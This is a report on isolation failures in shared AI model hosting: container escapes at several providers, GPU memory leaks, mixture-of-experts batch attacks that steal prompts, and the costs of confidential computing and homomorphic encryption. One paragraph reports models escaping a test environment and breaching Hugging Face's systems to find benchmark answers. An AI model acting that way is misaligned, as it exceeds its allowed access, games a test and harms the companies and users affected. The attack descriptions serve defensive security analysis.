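Wiz tested these barriers at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. As customers of each service, its researchers ran their own code in a container, a packaged program that the operating system separates from others on the same machine. The containers ran in clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

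| Service | Shared part that failed | What one customer could reach | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Cluster credentials and a store of built applications | Other customers' models and applications | Fixed the flaws and separated the areas where models run more strictly |
| Replicate | Network connection to a common request queue | All customers' prompts and results | Removed network privileges from models and encrypted internal traffic |
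| SAP AI Core | An internal network that trusted everyone on it | Customers' code, training data, models and cloud passwords | Fixed the reported flaws and replaced exposed passwords |

At Hugging Face, code in an uploaded model could obtain the credentials of the machine it ran on and use them to get other secrets in the cluster. Spaces, a service for hosting applications, had a second weakness. It isolated running applications well, but the machines that built them shared one registry, where the finished programs were stored. Any customer's build could therefore read or overwrite other customers' programs.

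Replicate had placed a trusted program, the director, between each model and Replicate's other systems. The model could not control the director but shared the director's network connection, and the director's messages to the queue were not encrypted. In *The risk in malicious AI models*, Wiz used a second account of its own to show that one customer could read and change another's requests and results.

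Three Replicate employees gave the company's account (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*). They had known that the traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave them more time to add it. They had missed that the two containers shared a network. Replicate removed the models' network privileges less than a day after consulting Wiz, and had encrypted the traffic by 20 February 2024. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

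SAP relied heavily on one barrier, a proxy that kept customers' code off the internal network. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that several services behind it required no password. One was a deployment tool that gave the researchers full control of the cluster. They could then read the keys customers had stored so SAP AI Core could fetch their data from Amazon and other cloud companies. A break-in at SAP could therefore have spread to systems that SAP doesn't run. Wiz got around SAP's first fix within 12 days, and SAP took almost four months from the first report to fix everything.

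### Similar failures in 2025 and 2026

The three companies fixed these flaws, but researchers later reached some of the same shared components by other routes. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. The flaw let a malicious container access the host machine's files. At Replicate, the researchers found the password to the central queue on the host, which again exposed customers' prompts and results. The 2024 fixes had closed one route to the queue, but customers still shared it. At DigitalOcean, credentials on the host gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

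They also tested Microsoft's Azure. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) reports that the same flaw had a minor effect at one of the three providers, set off alarms at another, and allowed a complete takeover of the service at the third. The difference presumably came from the barriers behind the container. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend adding a virtual machine, which has its own operating system, or a tool such as gVisor, which puts another layer between the container and the host. Both use some extra computing resources, but this seems worthwhile because in July 2025 Wiz disclosed a second flaw in the same toolkit that gave a container full control of the host.

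Hugging Face had another serious breach in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to a benchmark (Monroy 2026, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*).

Fireworks, the model host that accepts isolation keys for its prompt cache, had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, attackers used the company's own credentials to enter customer accounts, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. In the second, they got in through an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia reported that the stolen data included model weights and datasets, and that Uber was notifying nearly 150,000 drivers. The attackers also obtained a key that the software company Cursor had given Fireworks, and later published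 a malicious extension. Cache isolation keys could not have prevented any of this. A customer can limit the damage by giving its host only keys with narrow permissions that expire quickly.

### Data left behind on a GPU

A program can also read another program's data through a GPU they share, without breaking out of its container. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, which use a small, fast working area called local memory. Some chips did not clear this memory between kernels, so one customer's program could read what another's had left there.

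Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reported this flaw in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. Nvidia's GPUs, which most large services use, were not affected. In the paper's demonstration, one process listened to another user's conversation with a language model, even from a different container. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB per kernel and 181 MB per question, according to SC Media. TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* reports that the listener sometimes recovered the wrong company name, such as "Facebook" when the model had written "Google" or "Amazon".

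The direct remedy is to overwrite local memory when a kernel finishes. This should take little time, since overwriting 181 MB takes about 0.2 milliseconds even at 800 GB per second, the speed of that card's main memory, which is much slower than local memory. Adding the overwrite is the larger burden because, without an update from the manufacturer, programmers have to change every kernel that uses local memory, then check that the compiler hasn't removed the new instructions as unnecessary.

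The operator can also divide the GPU in hardware. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits one chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processing units and its own share of memory. On an A100 with 40 GB, seven partitions of 5 GB use 98 of the 108 processing units and 35 GB of the memory, which leaves about a tenth of the card unused. A partition also can't use capacity that another partition leaves idle. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 14 GB, so only two customers could run models of that size on this card at once.

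*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) showed that GPU partitions still shared one of the caches for memory addresses, which two cooperating programs could use to signal to each other. A service that cannot accept this has to give each customer a whole GPU.

### Requests in the same batch

Most services also process several customers' requests together in a batch, because the GPU can then read the weights once for all of them. The requests normally don't affect each other's answers, apart from small rounding differences. Some mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because they limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. A common limit is

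C = ⌈c·k·T / E⌉,

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, k the number of experts per token, E the number of experts, c a factor that allows some slack, and the brackets mean rounding up.

For example, with 8 tokens, 4 experts, one expert per token and no slack (c = 1), each expert can process at most two tokens. If an attacker's request comes first and two of its tokens go to the third expert, that expert is full. If a token from a nurse's question about a dose would then go to the same expert, the model skips the expert for that token or uses a less suitable one, which may change the answer.

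Hayes, Shumailov and Yona demonstrated this in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024), where malicious requests changed a model's output on harmless ones in what they described as a toy setting. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues used the same competition to steal a prompt. In their version, each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. If the attacker guesses the victim's text correctly, the guess and the original get identical scores and tie for the expert's last available place. The software breaks ties by position in the batch, so the attacker can recognise a correct guess by a change in their own output.

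This took about 100 queries per token on average, but it relied on strong assumptions. The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over where their requests went in the batch, and a victim whose prompt appeared in every batch, which means about 50,000 batches for a 500-token prompt. The model was a two-layer version of Mixtral, which normally has 32 layers and selects experts for each token. The experiments show that the channel exists, but they do little to show that a stranger could use it against a commercial service.

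The simplest remedy is to give every request its own limit, so that a customer's tokens compete only with each other. The operator can also remove the limit, but then the rest of the batch has to wait for the busiest expert. Shuffling the batch makes an attack less reliable but does not prevent interference. Separate batches for each customer do prevent it, but they waste capacity whenever a customer has few requests waiting.

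Ordinary software faults in batching may be a bigger danger. University of Maryland researchers sent many overlapping requests to vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, and found 16 vulnerabilities, ten of which developers have confirmed. Brachfeld (2026), in *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, reports that some put one user's private prompt into another's session and others silently corrupted unrelated answers. Users can easily mistake a corrupted answer for the model's hallucination, so they may never report it.

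### Three levels of confidentiality

A hospital that worries about these flaws can choose how much of its data the host can see. In ordinary serving, encryption protects a request only until it reaches the server, which decrypts it. The provider promises to isolate customers from one another, but its staff, the company that owns the machines and anyone who breaks in may be able to read the prompt.

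The security researcher HD Moore placed fake passwords in nearly 2 million requests and sent each to only one provider. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that strangers tried hundreds of the passwords, some within hours, which suggests a break-in at three or more hosting providers. Some resellers of model access had also recorded the prompts. Moore recommends running models on one's own machines where possible, and otherwise dealing directly with a major provider.

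Confidential computing encrypts data in memory outside a protected area of the processor and GPU, so the machine's owner can't read it. Before the hospital sends anything secret, the hardware produces a signed report of what it is running. The GPU signs its report with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A verification service compares the report with a list of approved software, and the hospital releases its data only if they match.

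NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* measured the slowdown with Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, on an HGX B300 server. Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5 per cent with prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0 to 3.6 per cent with prompts of 8,192. Encryption adds some delay to each piece of work that the processor sends to the GPU, and this delay is a smaller share of the total time when the pieces are large. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and they leave out any slowdown from moving from shared containers to virtual machines, because the baseline already ran in a virtual machine.

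Confidential computing mainly protects a customer from the provider, and it doesn't separate customers who use the same program inside the protected area. In November 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang on a NEAR AI server and could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). The company acknowledged that confidential computing doesn't protect against flaws in the software running inside the protected area.

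Protection from the provider also has limits. *TEE.fail* (2025) shows how to extract keys from Intel and AMD processors using a device, built for less than $1,000, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. A dishonest host could use those keys to fake the signed report. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the host has.

Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on data that it can't decrypt. Suppose the hospital's secret number is 1,001. It encrypts 3 as 3 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,010, and 5 as 5 + 4 × 1,001 = 4,009. The server adds the encrypted numbers and returns 11,019. The hospital divides by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 8, the sum of 3 and 5. If the server multiplies them instead, it gets 28,103,090, which leaves a remainder of 15, their product.

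An attacker could easily break this toy version. Real schemes add a small random error to each number. The error grows as the server computes, so the server has to keep refreshing the encrypted numbers, which takes a lot of time. The server can also only add and multiply encrypted numbers, so it has to approximate functions such as softmax.

With homomorphic encryption, the provider, its staff, other customers and anyone who breaks into the server see only encrypted numbers. The encryption doesn't guarantee that the server computed the right thing, and an attacker who gets into the hospital's own computers can still read everything.

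In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2026), Park and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on partly encrypted prompts, using eight Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs. Prompts could have up to 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 were encrypted. Processing the prompt took 85 seconds, and generating each token of the answer took 33 seconds. Without encryption, one of these GPUs takes about 14 milliseconds per token, the time needed to read 14 GB of weights at about 1,000 GB per second. The encrypted version takes about 2,400 times as long per token and, because it runs on eight GPUs, uses about 19,000 times as much GPU time.

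| Level | Who can read the prompt | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | The provider, the machine's owner, and anyone who breaks in | none |
| Confidential computing | Anyone who breaks into the software in the protected area, or attacks the hardware | 1.0 to 7.5% lower throughput (397 billion parameters, HGX B300) |
| Homomorphic encryption | Only the holder of the key | about 2,400 times slower (7 billion parameters, eight RTX 4090s) |

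### Protecting the most sensitive tenth

The cost of Papernot's suggestion, to use encrypted computation only for the more confidential data, depends on how many requests need it. If a share p of requests goes to a level that needs s times the usual GPU time, the average request needs

1 + p(s − 1)

times as much as before. At a tenth of requests, confidential computing adds less than 1 per cent to the total, even with the largest slowdown that NVIDIA measured. Homomorphic encryption multiplies the total by about 1,900.

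Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 requests a day to Llama-2-7B and each answer has 200 tokens. Suppose also that confidential computing would slow this smaller model by the same 7.5 per cent on a GPU that supports it.

| Arrangement | GPU time per day (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary serving for all requests | 47 minutes |
| Confidential computing for a tenth | 47 minutes |
| Confidential computing for all | 50 minutes |
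| Homomorphic encryption for a tenth | 62 days |
| Homomorphic encryption for all | 619 days |

Sorting requests by sensitivity has little benefit with confidential computing. Protecting all of them takes about three more minutes of GPU time a day than protecting a tenth, and nobody has to decide which are sensitive. If a filter missed 5 per cent of the 100 sensitive requests each day, it would send five patients' details to ordinary servers.

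With homomorphic encryption, sorting saves nine-tenths of the extra GPU time, but the rest still occupies 62 GPUs around the clock. Each answer takes nearly two hours, which is too long for a nurse to wait. If the hospital doubled its total GPU time, it could encrypt only about one request in 19,000, or one every 19 days. Smaller models are more practical for tasks that can wait, such as sorting referral letters overnight. In *THOR* (2025), Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, on 128 encrypted tokens in about ten minutes with a single GPU.

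The hospital would have to sort the requests on its own computers, because a provider would have to read them to sort them. The choice of level can also leak information. If only questions about HIV or psychiatric care go to the encrypted service, anyone who sees the traffic can tell when a physician asks one, unless the hospital also sends some ordinary questions there.
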